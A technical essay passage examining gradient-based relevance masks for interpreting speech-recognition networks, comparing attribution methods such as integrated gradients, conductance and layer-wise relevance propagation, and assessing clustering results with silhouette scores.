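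Subtracting the minimum seems inconsistent with the reasons Krug and Stober give for their design. They do not subtract a data-set average from the gradients, because a gradient of zero would then lose its meaning. Subtracting the minimum has the same effect whenever the minimum is above zero, because a mask value of 0 then no longer means that the unit is irrelevant.

The damage is probably small in the speech models. The minimum covers all channels and positions, and alignment fills the edges of the gradient maps with zeros, so the smallest average is likely close to zero. Rescaling then amounts to dividing by the maximum. A small fully connected layer has no padding and far fewer values, so an analyst should check its minimum before relying on the mask.

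The maximum can distort the mask as well. With average gradients of 0, 1, 2 and 20, the mask is (0, 0.05, 0.1, 1), so a single large value pushes the others towards zero. The 2021 version's smoothing of gradient spikes does not prevent this, because *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* specifies that it applies only to alignment. Averaging over the group weakens a spike that occurs in only a few inputs, but does not help if it occurs at the same place in most of them.

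Differences in scale between groups disappear in every layer, whatever the minimum. Average gradients of (0, 1, 2) in one group and (0, 10, 20) in another both become (0, 0.5, 1), although the second group's logit is ten times as sensitive. Weighted values can therefore rank units within a group, but a higher value in one group than in another does not mean that the unit matters more there. To compare groups, the analyst can divide them all by one common maximum, which here gives (0, 0.05, 0.1) and (0, 0.5, 1).

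### Differences between the published masks

The three descriptions of the mask agree in outline but not in detail.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of | "a one-hot-vector for the predicted grapheme" | The highest logit | The highest logit |
| Absolute values in the mask | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, before averaging |
| Rescaling | To the range 0 to 1, no formula | To the range 0 to 1, no formula | By minimum and maximum |
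| Default baseline | All inputs | All inputs | Average of group averages |
| Use of the mask | Always | Always | Optional |

A one-hot vector has a 1 for one output, here the predicted letter (or grapheme), and 0 for all others. It is constant, so taken literally it has no gradient. Krug and Stober presumably mean that the vector selects the output to differentiate, as is usual when programming a backward pass. They don't say whether that output is a logit or a probability. The gradient of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p × (1 − p), which is 0.24 for p = 0.6 but only about 0.01 for p = 0.99, so a mask based on probabilities would come mainly from inputs the network was unsure about. Krug and Stober's 2018 alignment method, on which the 2020 version builds, used logits, so the 2020 mask probably did too.

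The missing absolute values are a more serious problem. The papers of 2020 and 2021 use absolute gradients to find the alignment point, but for the mask they only describe averaging the gradients and scaling the result. If the gradients keep their signs, scaling turns −2, 0 and +2 into 0, 0.5 and 1. A unit that strongly opposes the prediction then gets the lowest mask value, below that of an irrelevant unit. In the four-unit example, the gradients (2, 0, 1, −1) would give a mask of (1, 0.33, 0.67, 0) and a weighted profile of (+1, +0.67, 0, 0), which brings back the irrelevant h₂ and removes h₄.

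The result also depends on when the program takes the absolute value. The next table compares the options for four other units, one of which raises the logit for half of the inputs and lowers it for the rest.

| Gradient of the unit | Mask from signed averages | Mask from absolute values taken after averaging | Mask from absolute values taken before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
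| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always +2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +2 for half of the inputs, −2 for the others | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Only the version in Krug's dissertation, with absolute values taken before averaging, gives all three influential units a high mask value.

The published profiles suggest that the earlier code used the absolute values of the gradients. If the gradients had kept their signs, a gradient of zero would have been somewhere in the middle of the mask's range, at about 0.5 if the largest positive and negative values were similar in size. The padding at the edges of a frame has a gradient of zero, so its false patterns would have survived at roughly half their strength. In the 2021 paper, the mask removes these patterns, and the values fall to zero away from the centre. Krug and Stober report the same fall to zero. Zero gradients therefore seem to have received mask values near zero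 in both studies, which fits absolute values much better than signed ones. The profiles do not show whether the researchers took the absolute values before or after averaging.

Some later work dropped the mask. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) describes a method for drawing a layer as a flat map, with units of similar activity close together. The method subtracts the average over all groups and uses the resulting activation profiles to lay out the map, without a gradient step. The maps show how activity differs between groups, but not which of those differences affect the output.

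### The mask in the last layers

In the last hidden layer, the mask contains very little information about the inputs. Each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a constant, so its gradient is its set of output weights, which is the same for every input with the same prediction. For a group of inputs that the network labels "s", the mask is the rescaled absolute values of the weights leading to "s". In the speech models, each weight also includes the fixed factor from batch normalisation. Class activation mapping, an earlier technique for images, weights its feature maps by the same output weights but keeps their signs.

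For a weighted sum, the gradient is exact for changes of any size, and the covariance problem does not arise within such a group. But the mask then has to agree across inputs, so its agreement across thousands of them is not evidence of a consistent pattern in the data.

The first ten of the letter model's twelve layers account for its whole receptive field, so the filters of the last two must be only one position wide. The logit at the centre of the frame therefore depends on only one of the 103 positions in the last hidden layer. The gradients at all other positions are zero, so the weighted profile reduces to one number per channel.

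Krug's illustration of the mask may also come from a last hidden layer. In it, the mask reduces the largest values in a small MNIST network from about 1 to about 0.4. If this is the one-layer network in the dissertation's overview of models, its hidden units feed the logits directly. The illustration would then show activation profiles multiplied by output weights and reveal little about how the mask behaves deeper inside a network.

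At the output layer, the mask keeps only the letters that the network predicts for frames in the group. The gradient of the highest logit is 1 with respect to itself and 0 with respect to every other logit. If all frames in a group have the same predicted letter, the mask is therefore 1 for that letter and 0 for the rest, which leaves a single nonzero value in the weighted profile. For groups based on annotations, each letter's average gradient is the share of frames for which the network predicts it. If the network labels 70% of a phoneme's frames "c", 20% "k" and 10% "q", the mask is 1 for "c", about 0.29 for "k", about 0.14 for "q" and 0 for every other letter.

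The mask undoes the benefit of switching from probabilities to logits at the output layer. It makes the cosine distance between any two predicted letters exactly 1. The Euclidean distance is √(p² + q²), where p and q are the values the mask leaves for the two letters, so letters with values of 3 and 4 are always 5 apart, however similar their other logits are. Letters with small values are close together even if their other logits are very different.

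*Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* presents clusters of letters at the output layer but doesn't state whether the mask was applied there. If it was, the clusters reflect how far each winning logit rises above its baseline, not which letters the network treats as similar. Leaving out the mask at the output layer avoids this problem, and the mask isn't needed there because the logits already determine the prediction.

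## Choosing the measure of relevance

The mask so far comes from absolute gradients, but the calculation works with any measure that gives one number per unit. Most alternatives started as ways to draw heat maps over images. They also work on a hidden layer if the analyst treats its activations as the input to the rest of the network.

Some of these measures are rates and others are amounts. The gradient is a rate, the change in the logit per unit of activation. Gradient times activation is an amount, an estimate of how much the unit contributes to the logit. A mask should normally be a rate, because it multiplies the activation profile and an amount would count the activation twice. An analyst who prefers an amount can use it in place of the whole weighted profile.

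### Gradient times activation

For one unit and one input, the two simplest measures are

absolute gradient = |∂z/∂h|

gradient times activation = h × ∂z/∂h

Both need one forward and one backward pass.

In the four-unit network z = 2h₁ + 0h₂ + h₃ − h₄, group A's average activations are (3, 4, 2, 0), so gradient times activation gives (6, 0, 2, 0), which sums to the logit of 8. This measure restores h₃, which the baseline had removed from the weighted profile. But it drops h₄ because the unit's average activation is zero, even though "a" benefits when h₄ is inactive.

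The measure works less well as a mask than the gradient does. Rescaled, it becomes (1, 0, 0.33, 0), and the weighted profile becomes (+1, 0, 0, 0). h₃ is still zero, and now h₄ is zero too. This supports the choice in *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* to use the product of absolute gradient and activation only for alignment and the gradient alone for the mask.

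Gradient times activation, used on its own and averaged over the group, instead measures how much each unit contributed to the score. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient before averaging, so it includes the covariance between them, which multiplying two separate averages would omit.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Neither measure works where the network has levelled off. Suppose z = 2 min(h, 2) and h = 4. A small change in h doesn't change z, so the gradient and gradient times activation are both 0. Yet setting h to 0 lowers z from 4 to 0.

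Gradient times activation can also overstate a unit's effect. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes a unit that has an effect only above a threshold, such as z = max(h − 1, 0), where h is the activation and z is the logit. At h = 1.1 the logit is 0.1, but gradient times activation is 1.1, eleven times as large.

Integrated gradients deal with both cases by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline b to the actual activation:

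IG = (h − b) × average of ∂z/∂h on the straight line from b to h

In the saturated example with b = 0, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 1, so the result is 4 × 1 = 4, which is the full effect of removing the unit. In the threshold example, the result is 0.1. If all the units in a layer move along the path together, their values add up to the difference between the logit at the actual activations and the logit at the baseline. This property is called completeness.

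A program approximates integrated gradients with a limited number of steps. If it takes the gradient at the end of each step, the saturated example gives 0 with one step, 2.67 with three and 3.2 with five. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both plain gradients and integrated gradients with few steps among the methods that miss important features because of saturation. If the values do not add up to the change in the logit, as completeness requires, the path needs more steps.

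The result also depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Average gradient on the path to h = 4 | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

All three values are correct, but they measure different things. A baseline of 0 gives the unit's contribution compared with being silent, while a baseline of 3 shows that the rise from 3 to 4 did not matter. For a mask, the activation profile's own baseline seems the natural starting point. The mask would then be the absolute value of the path-averaged gradient, without the factor (h − b), which the profile already includes.

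The amount of computation grows with the number of steps. Ten steps on all 330,000 frames of the speech data would take 3.3 million backward passes, though only through the layers above the one under study. Sampling 500 frames from each of 61 phoneme groups reduces this to at most 305,000 passes, slightly fewer than plain gradients take on the full data set.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that needs less compute because it takes the gradient at only one random point on the path. It gives the same result on average and suits group averages well, since the random errors cancel over many inputs. But the errors cancel only if the gradients are averaged with their signs. If a gradient is +2 on half of the path and −2 on the other half, the integrated gradient is 0, while the absolute value at any random point is 2.

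### Conductance

A straight line between two sets of hidden activations may pass through combinations that no input produces. Conductance avoids this by changing the input instead. It fades the input in from a baseline, such as a black image, and follows each hidden unit as it responds. Dhamdhere and colleagues defined it by summing over every input value:

conductance = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ (∂z/∂h) × (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

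Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline input, and α runs from 0 to 1 as one turns into the other. This was slow to compute, so they tested only 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, used the chain rule to show that the sum over inputs is unnecessary. With n steps, the formula becomes

conductance ≈ Σ (gradient at step i) × (change in h from step i − 1 to step i)

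Like integrated gradients, conductances add up over a layer to the change in the logit. Each step requires a pass through the whole network.

*Matryoshka attribution* gives a formula that looks almost the same as conductance, but it averages the gradients along the input path first and then multiplies by the unit's total change. The two results can differ greatly. Suppose h stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises evenly to 4, with z = 2 min(h, 2) as before. The gradient is 2 for three quarters of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1.5 and the formula gives 6, although z changes by only 4. Conductance gives 4 because it gives no weight to gradients from the first half, where h does not change.

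Conductance, however, can be nonzero for a unit that is inactive on the real input. If a unit's activation rises from 0 to 2 along the path while the gradient is 3, then falls back to 0 while the gradient is 1, its conductance is 6 − 2 = 4. Yet removing the unit would not change the output for the real input. The path also passes through half-faded recordings, which are not speech, and a spectrogram on a logarithmic scale has no obvious equivalent of a black image to start from. For these reasons, a path between hidden activations seems a better choice for a mask than a path between inputs.

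Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three other measures on the filters of an image classifier. In the first test, they ablated each measure's ten highest-ranked filters per image, one at a time, and correlated the scores with the drop in the predicted logit. In the second, they trained small classifiers on the filters that each measure ranked highest for a class. This table gives the accuracy over four sets of five classes.

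| Measure | Correlation with ablation | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Path-averaged gradient without activation | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

The correlation of only 0.07 for activations alone is good evidence that they should be weighted in some way. The gradient alone also does poorly, but this is not evidence against gradient masks, because a weighted profile multiplies the activation by the gradient.

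Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the ablation test artificially favours gradient times activation, since removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient in one large step. But some analysts want to know what happens when a single unit is removed. The test measures this directly, and gradient times activation predicted it better than conductance while taking less compute. Conductance did better on the second test, which is closer to the purpose of a group profile. However, that test shows which filters distinguish the classes, and a filter can do that without influencing the network's answer.

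Shrikumar and colleagues ran a different ablation test on a digit classifier. They reset the 10% of units furthest from their baseline all at once and compared the change in the output with the sum of the scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance with ten steps, which took 564 seconds, and 255.3 for gradient times the difference from the baseline, which took 14 seconds. They warn that saturation could prevent such a close match elsewhere, but the result shows that extra computation does not always improve accuracy.

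DeepLIFT was the most accurate method in that test, with an error of 145.7 and a runtime of 15 seconds. It replaces gradients with slopes between the baseline and the actual value, so in the saturated example it uses (4 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 1 and returns 4 without following a path. However, its scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

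Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it. The basic rule divides it in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼhᵢ / Σₖ wₖⱼhₖ) × Rⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer, and R is relevance. The procedure takes one forward pass and one modified backward pass.

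In the four-unit network, h₁ = 3 contributes 6 of the logit's 8 points, so its relevance is 6. Suppose h₁ is a weighted sum of three units in the layer below, 2a₁ + a₂ − a₃, with activations (1, 3, 2). The table below shows how the basic rule divides the 6 points. The last row gives the result of the z⁺-rule, a popular variant that counts only positive contributions.

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
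| Activation | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Weight to h₁ | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Contribution to h₁ | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Relevance by the basic rule | 4 | 6 | −4 |
| Relevance by the z⁺-rule | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0 |

Both rows add up to 6. The z⁺-rule produces cleaner heat maps, but a₃ now seems irrelevant even though it lowers h₁ by 2.

The basic rule gives the same values as gradient times activation. For a₁, the gradient is 2 × 2 = 4 and the activation is 1, so the product is 4. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that this holds for any network made of weighted sums, max-pooling and activation functions that replace negative sums with zero. The speech models are networks of this kind because their batch normalisation only rescales, so the basic rule would add nothing to gradient times activation there. The z⁺-rule has a serious fault, which the randomisation tests below show. LRP becomes useful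 in networks with other kinds of layers, especially transformers.

| Measure | Rate or amount | Passes per input | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | Rate | One | Masks, and finding silent units that would matter if active |
| Gradient times activation | Amount | One | Finding what supplied the score |
| Integrated gradients | Amount, or a rate without the factor (h − b) | One per step, through the later layers | Layers followed by saturation |
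| Conductance | Amount | One per step, through the whole network | Inputs with a natural baseline |
| LRP | Amount, or a rate if divided by the activation | One, with changed rules | Transformers |

*Matryoshka attribution* also compares methods that train a mask directly. These methods give each component an adjustable value and optimise the values to preserve the output, with a penalty that pushes most of them towards zero. The comparison allows each method 5,000 training steps, which take far more compute than a backward pass.

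### Which output to differentiate

Every measure also needs a target, the number whose changes it tracks. The published masks use the logit of the network's own prediction. The alternatives are the logit of one fixed class, the difference between two logits, and the loss, which is the error that training minimises.

The choice matters most for groups that contain wrong predictions. For example, a group might contain ten inputs that annotators labelled "a", of which the network labels eight "a" and two "b". The logits are those of the four-unit network, 2h₁ + h₃ − h₄ for "a" and h₃ + 2h₄ for "b". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, as is usual for classifiers. The network gives "a" a probability of 0.99 on the eight inputs it gets right and 0.01 on the two it gets wrong.

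| Target | Absolute gradients, correct inputs | Absolute gradients, wrong inputs | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted logit | (2, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 2) | (1.6, 0, 1, 1.2) |
| Logit for "a" | (2, 0, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1, 1) |
| Logit for "a" minus logit for "b" | (2, 0, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 0, 3) |
| Loss | (0.02, 0, 0, 0.03) | (1.98, 0, 0, 2.97) | (0.41, 0, 0, 0.62) |

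If relevance is computed from the predicted logit, the average mixes units that support "a" with units that support "b". It then describes how the network arrives at its predictions for these inputs, whether or not they are correct. Splitting the group into correct and wrong predictions separates the two sets of units. Using the logit for "a" instead shows which units raise or lower that logit, even on misclassified inputs, which helps explain why the network didn't predict "a" for them.

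The difference between the logits gives h₃ zero relevance, because h₃ raises both by the same amount. It makes h₄ the most important unit, because h₄ lowers one logit and raises the other. The difference is therefore the best target for explaining why the network chose one answer over another, but the analyst has to choose which other answer to compare against. If there is no obvious choice, the analyst can subtract the average of all logits, as Shrikumar and colleagues do. For wrong predictions, subtracting the right answer's logit from the predicted one shows which units led the network to favor the wrong answer.

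The loss is a poor target for a group profile. In this example, the two wrong inputs supply 96% of the average because a confident correct answer leaves almost no error to reduce. The rescaled mask happens to be the same here as for the difference, but in a deep network, where gradients vary between inputs, it would mostly reflect the mistakes. That could be useful for studying errors, though it would misrepresent the group.

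In the speech studies, the letter model has no logits for phonemes. When the researchers group its frames by phoneme, they therefore cannot use a fixed logit or a loss for the annotated class as the target, but they can always use the predicted logit.

### Tests with randomised weights

A relevance measure should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. If a measure's heat maps stay the same in either case, they cannot explain how the trained network reaches its answers.

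Plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every activation function during the backward pass, failed. Sixt and colleagues later found an error in the code that had exaggerated the failure in early layers. After they corrected it, guided backpropagation still did not respond to randomising the last layer.

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signs of the values changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the absolute values still resembled the original map. Both methods multiply by the input, so a picture of a bird multiplied by random gradients still looks like a bird. This is another reason to leave the activation out of masks, which use absolute values. A weighted profile has the same weakness, because randomising the later layers leaves the activation profile unchanged.

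Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why guided backpropagation fails. They proved that in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever logit it starts from. Plain gradients in the same network are random noise, as they should be. They found a similar difference in a trained image classifier, where the plain gradient changed greatly with the chosen logit but the guided backpropagation result hardly changed.

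Sixt and colleagues found a similar fault in LRP's z⁺-rule. Because the rule passes back only positive shares, every layer mixes them further, and the starting point matters less and less. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. If all relevance starts at the first unit, the split is 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.08 to 49.92 after four. Starting at the second unit reverses these splits, so after four layers the two results are nearly identical. The basic rule avoids this problem because it also passes back negative shares.

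One test on 200 images compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical maps. The faulty methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

| Method | Response to randomised later layers |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes |
| Grad-CAM, which weights feature maps by averaged gradients | Changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, absolute values stay similar |
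| LRP with the basic rule | Changes |
| DeepLIFT | Changes |
| LRP with the z⁺-rule | Hardly changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes |

A mask from the z⁺-rule would be almost the same for "a" and "t" in the early layers of a twelve-layer speech model, so it would not be specific to the group. Sixt and colleagues suggest that such faults went unnoticed partly because researchers can easily blame the network for an unreasonable explanation.

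Later work has qualified the tests without overturning them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that methods with unmodified gradients respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the data. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps from modified backpropagation represent the input information behind a decision, not how important that information is. If so, these maps don't provide the importance scores that a mask needs.

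All these tests evaluate maps of the input. A measure that passes them depends on the network's weights, which is a minimum requirement, but it may still rank hidden units badly.

### Relevance propagation in transformers

Recent work on language models tests relevance measures directly on hidden activations. Transformers, the networks behind these models, have layers that make plain gradients less reliable. One such layer divides its activations by their overall size. Suppose it receives 3 and 4 and divides both by √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the output is the first result, 3/5 = 0.6. Gradient times activation gives +0.384 for the first unit and −0.384 for the second. The sum is zero for any pair of activations, because scaling both by the same factor leaves the output unchanged.

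*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) adapted LRP to such layers by treating parts of the calculation as constants in the backward pass. If the 5 is a constant, the relevance is 0.6 for the first unit and 0 for the second, which adds up to the output. However, removing the second unit would raise the output from 0.6 to 1, and the rule does not capture that effect. This matters less in a layer with thousands of units, where a single unit usually has little influence on the overall size.

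The method also treats attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, as constants, and it halves the gradients where two activations multiply each other. For activation functions, it holds the ratio of output to input constant. In z = 2 min(h, 2) at h = 4, the activation function min(h, 2) outputs 2, so the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5 and the relevance is 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4. This recovers the effect of a saturated unit in a single backward pass. The proof by Sixt and colleagues does not apply to versions in which the weighted sums keep their signs, such as the one that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes.

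Jafari and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives something to another. The model has to name the recipient, and the second prompt in each pair swaps the two names. The researchers replaced activations from one prompt with those from the other and measured how much the difference between the two names' logits changed. They then correlated these measured effects with two estimates, each of which multiplies the change in activation by a rate. The rate is the plain gradient in one estimate (a method called attribution patching) and the LRP coefficient in the other.

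LRP did better than plain gradients in all eight models, which had up to 7 billion parameters. The largest gap the researchers highlight is for the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation was 0.006 for plain gradients and 0.956 for LRP. A mask made from plain gradients could therefore be close to useless in some layers of a transformer. But the researchers summed the scores over all the dimensions of each output before correlating them, so the test shows that LRP finds the right layers and words but doesn't show whether it ranks individual units correctly.

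There is less evidence about individual units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used gradient-based scores to select neurons for a subject-verb agreement task, and about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compared LRP with eight-step integrated gradients on the neurons of Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters. The two measures shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons that remained after causal tests were in the top 35 of both.

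For LRP, that last result partly reflects the study's design, which used LRP scores to choose the neurons to test. The agreement with integrated gradients is more informative because that method handles saturation differently. An analyst can make the same comparison with little compute by running both measures on a few hundred inputs. Where the rankings differ, the choice of measure affects the mask, and ablating the units ranked differently shows which ranking better matches their effect on the output.

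## Reading the profiles: results from speech recognition

In the input layer, each value in a profile belongs to a particular time and frequency, so a plot of the profile looks much like a spectrogram. The channels in a hidden layer have no meaningful order, so the researchers either picked out the channels that responded most strongly or measured how far apart the groups' profiles were.

### The input layer

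In the published plots, red marks frequencies that are louder in the group than in the data set as a whole, and blue marks quieter ones. In a weighted profile, white means either that the sound is about as loud as usual at that point or that the gradient there is small and the mask has reduced the value.

*Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* shows the twelve-layer letter model's profiles for "a" and "t" with and without the mask. Without the mask, both letters have a pattern across the whole frame. The mask removes the false values caused by padding and leaves only the pattern around the centre.

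The remaining pattern looks like speech, with the vowel formants and the abrupt change of "t" described earlier. The formants cover a wider range of frequencies than in a single recording, probably because the average includes many speakers. In 2020, Krug and Stober found formants at the same frequencies with a different network and different recordings.

This match is good evidence that the grouping and alignment work, but it provides little evidence about the network. Any well-aligned average of "ae" recordings has formants near 700 and 1,900 Hz, because those are properties of the vowel. An analyst with annotated recordings could produce the same picture without a network. Only the alignment and the mask add information about the model, and the mask's main visible effect is to remove whatever is far from the centre.

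Both papers claim the mask guarantees that only regions important for the prediction remain. A high value does require a high average gradient, but the mask also hides regions that matter in only a few of a group's frames, because their average gradient is low.

### The most responsive channels

For hidden layers, Krug and Stober draw each channel as a line over time and lay all the lines on top of each other, in the style of recordings from nerve cells. They then rank the channels by the size of the responsiveness score r defined earlier. To find out what the five highest-ranked channels respond to, they construct a synthetic spectrogram:

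1. Start with faint random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record each channel's weighted sum at one moment, before the activation function.
3. Adjust the spectrogram to raise the sums of channels with a positive r and lower those of channels with a negative r.
4. Penalise large values, so that the result does not become loud everywhere.
5. Repeat for 16 rounds.

The sums from before the activation function give the procedure a gradient to follow even for a silent channel.

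In the second layer, the synthetic input for "ae" has high intensities around 700 and 1,900 Hz, which are the vowel's formants. The input for "t" has several quick changes from loud to quiet. Krug and Stober suggest that the five "t" channels detect the same change in different contexts, since none of them peaks twice in the profile.

This evidence is stronger than the plots of the input layer because the procedure starts from noise and uses no recordings, so the two formants must come from what the filters have learned. However, the published examples cover only two phonemes in a layer close to the input. Krug and Stober also do not compare these channels with the five that an unmasked profile would have selected, so the experiment does not show that the mask improved the choice.

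In deeper layers, the synthetic inputs differed between groups but were repetitive and unlike speech, and the paper leaves them out. Stronger penalties would make them look more natural, but Krug and Stober warn that the result could be misleading.

### Clusters and the silhouette score

The other way to read hidden layers is to check which groups have similar profiles. The researchers did this with hierarchical clustering, which starts with each group in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest. They used complete linkage, which defines the distance between two clusters as the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. They stopped merging at a threshold set at a percentile of the distances.

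The silhouette score measures how clearly the resulting clusters are separated. For one group, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A group's score is close to 1 if the group is deep inside a well-separated cluster, about 0 if it is on a border, and negative if it is closer to another cluster than to its own. A group alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. The layer's score is the average over all groups.

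Suppose the profiles of four phonemes are single numbers: 0 for "aa", 1 for "ae", 5 for "p" and 7 for "t".

| Threshold | Clusters | Scores of "aa", "ae", "p" and "t" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "aa" and "ae"; "p" and "t" | 0.83, 0.80, 0.56, 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 1.5 | "aa" and "ae"; "p"; "t" | 0.80, 0.75, 0, 0 | 0.39 |

The profiles are identical in both rows, and only the threshold differs.

Clusters can score high without making phonetic sense, so the researchers also inspected them by eye. The score also does not measure how well a layer distinguishes individual groups. If all profiles are equally far apart, a and b are equal and the score is 0 however the profiles are divided, even though they may be easy to tell apart.

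### A test with an expected answer

The combined models described earlier allow a test of this approach, because phonemes should form their clearest clusters at layer 5. The 2021 study computed silhouette scores at four thresholds (the 87th, 90th, 93rd and 96th percentiles). The average score at layer 5 was 0.15 with the first five layers frozen and 0.16 after further training. The reference letter model, which was never trained on a phoneme task, scored 0.09.

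The difference is in the expected direction, but it depends on the threshold. The combined models' scores rise sharply from layer 4 to layer 5 at the 93rd and 96th percentiles, but the reference model scores higher than the combined models at the 87th and 90th. The researchers therefore advise against relying on a single threshold. Part of the contrast at the higher thresholds comes from a drop in the reference model's score at layer 5, which the researchers regard as a coincidence.

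Layer 5 does not have the highest average score either. The frozen model scores 0.21 at its output layer, which represents letters and should be a poor place to find phonemes. The reference model scores 0.31 there, and this gap of 0.10 is larger than the gap at layer 5. Scores from different layers are only roughly comparable, because layers differ in size and in the spread of their distances. But if they are not comparable, the method cannot identify the layer that represents phonemes best, which was the purpose of the test. The study also has only one network of each kind, so the gap of 0.06 or 0.07 at layer 5 could be ordinary variation between training runs.

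The clusters are hard to interpret. At the 96th percentile, the frozen model has two clusters of three or more phonemes in layer 4 and one large cluster in layer 5. The researchers count the single cluster as a success, because a network that can distinguish all phonemes might space them evenly. However, a layer that barely distinguishes phonemes would also produce one large cluster. Evenly spaced profiles score close to 0 among themselves, so the high score must come mainly from the few phonemes outside the large cluster. Training a simple classifier to identify the phoneme from the layer's activations would show which explanation is right.

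The reference model has more recognisable clusters, including one in layer 5 that contains most of the vowels. But from layer 4 to layer 5, 35.4% of all phoneme pairs either join the same cluster or separate into different ones. The network may reorganise the sounds between the two layers, or the clusters may be unstable. Clustering two halves of the recordings separately would show how many pairs change even when the layer stays the same.

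### Letters or phonemes

A network that turns speech into letters might first work out the phonemes. To look for this step, the researchers clustered profiles of letters and profiles of phonemes in the same network and compared the scores.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter model | 11 layers, LibriSpeech | 12 layers, TIMIT |
| Source of phoneme labels | A second network, from the spelling | Human annotators |
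| Higher silhouette scores | Phonemes in the deeper layers | Letters in all layers except the last two |
| Recognisable phonetic clusters | From layer 10 onwards | In layer 5 but not in the output layer |

Phonemes score higher than letters near the output in every study, but the results differ for most other layers. The studies use different networks, recordings, labels and thresholds, so the cause of these differences is unclear.

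In both studies, the highest-scoring layers did not have the most sensible clusters. In 2020, phonemes scored highest in layer 9, but the clusters there were large and mixed different kinds of sound. In 2021, phonemes scored lowest in layer 5, yet that layer grouped the nasals "n", "ng" and "eng", the fricatives "s", "z", "sh" and "zh", and the plosives "p", "b", "k" and "g". The researchers conclude that the score helps to choose layers for closer study but cannot by itself reveal meaningful concepts. The score may not be reliable even for choosing layers, since ranking the 2021 layers by phoneme score would have put layer 5 last.

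At the output layer of the 2021 model, the vowel letters form one cluster and letters for hissing sounds another. But the similar-sounding letters "p" and "b" are far apart, as are "t" and "d". The researchers suggest that the network can easily distinguish these letters. Applying the mask at the output layer would also produce distances unrelated to how the letters sound, as the arithmetic of the mask showed.

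### The letter "j"

The highest letter score in 2021 came from layer 5 at the 96th percentile, where the clustering put "j" in one cluster and the other 25 letters in another. "j" is the predicted letter for only 160 frames, the fewest of any letter, and the researchers suspect that its rarity produced the score.

The method gives grounds for this suspicion, because random error in a letter's average increases its expected squared distance from every other average by σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the letter's frames and n is the number of frames. This increase is more than 60 times as large for a letter with 160 frames as for an equally varied letter with 10,000.

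The choice of threshold then lets one distant letter produce a high score. The 26 letters form 325 pairs, 25 of which include "j". If "j" is further from every other letter than those letters are from one another, its 25 distances are the largest 7.7% of all distances. A threshold at the 96th percentile falls among them, so all the other letters merge into one cluster while "j" stays alone. The 25 merged letters get good scores because the only other cluster, "j", is far away.

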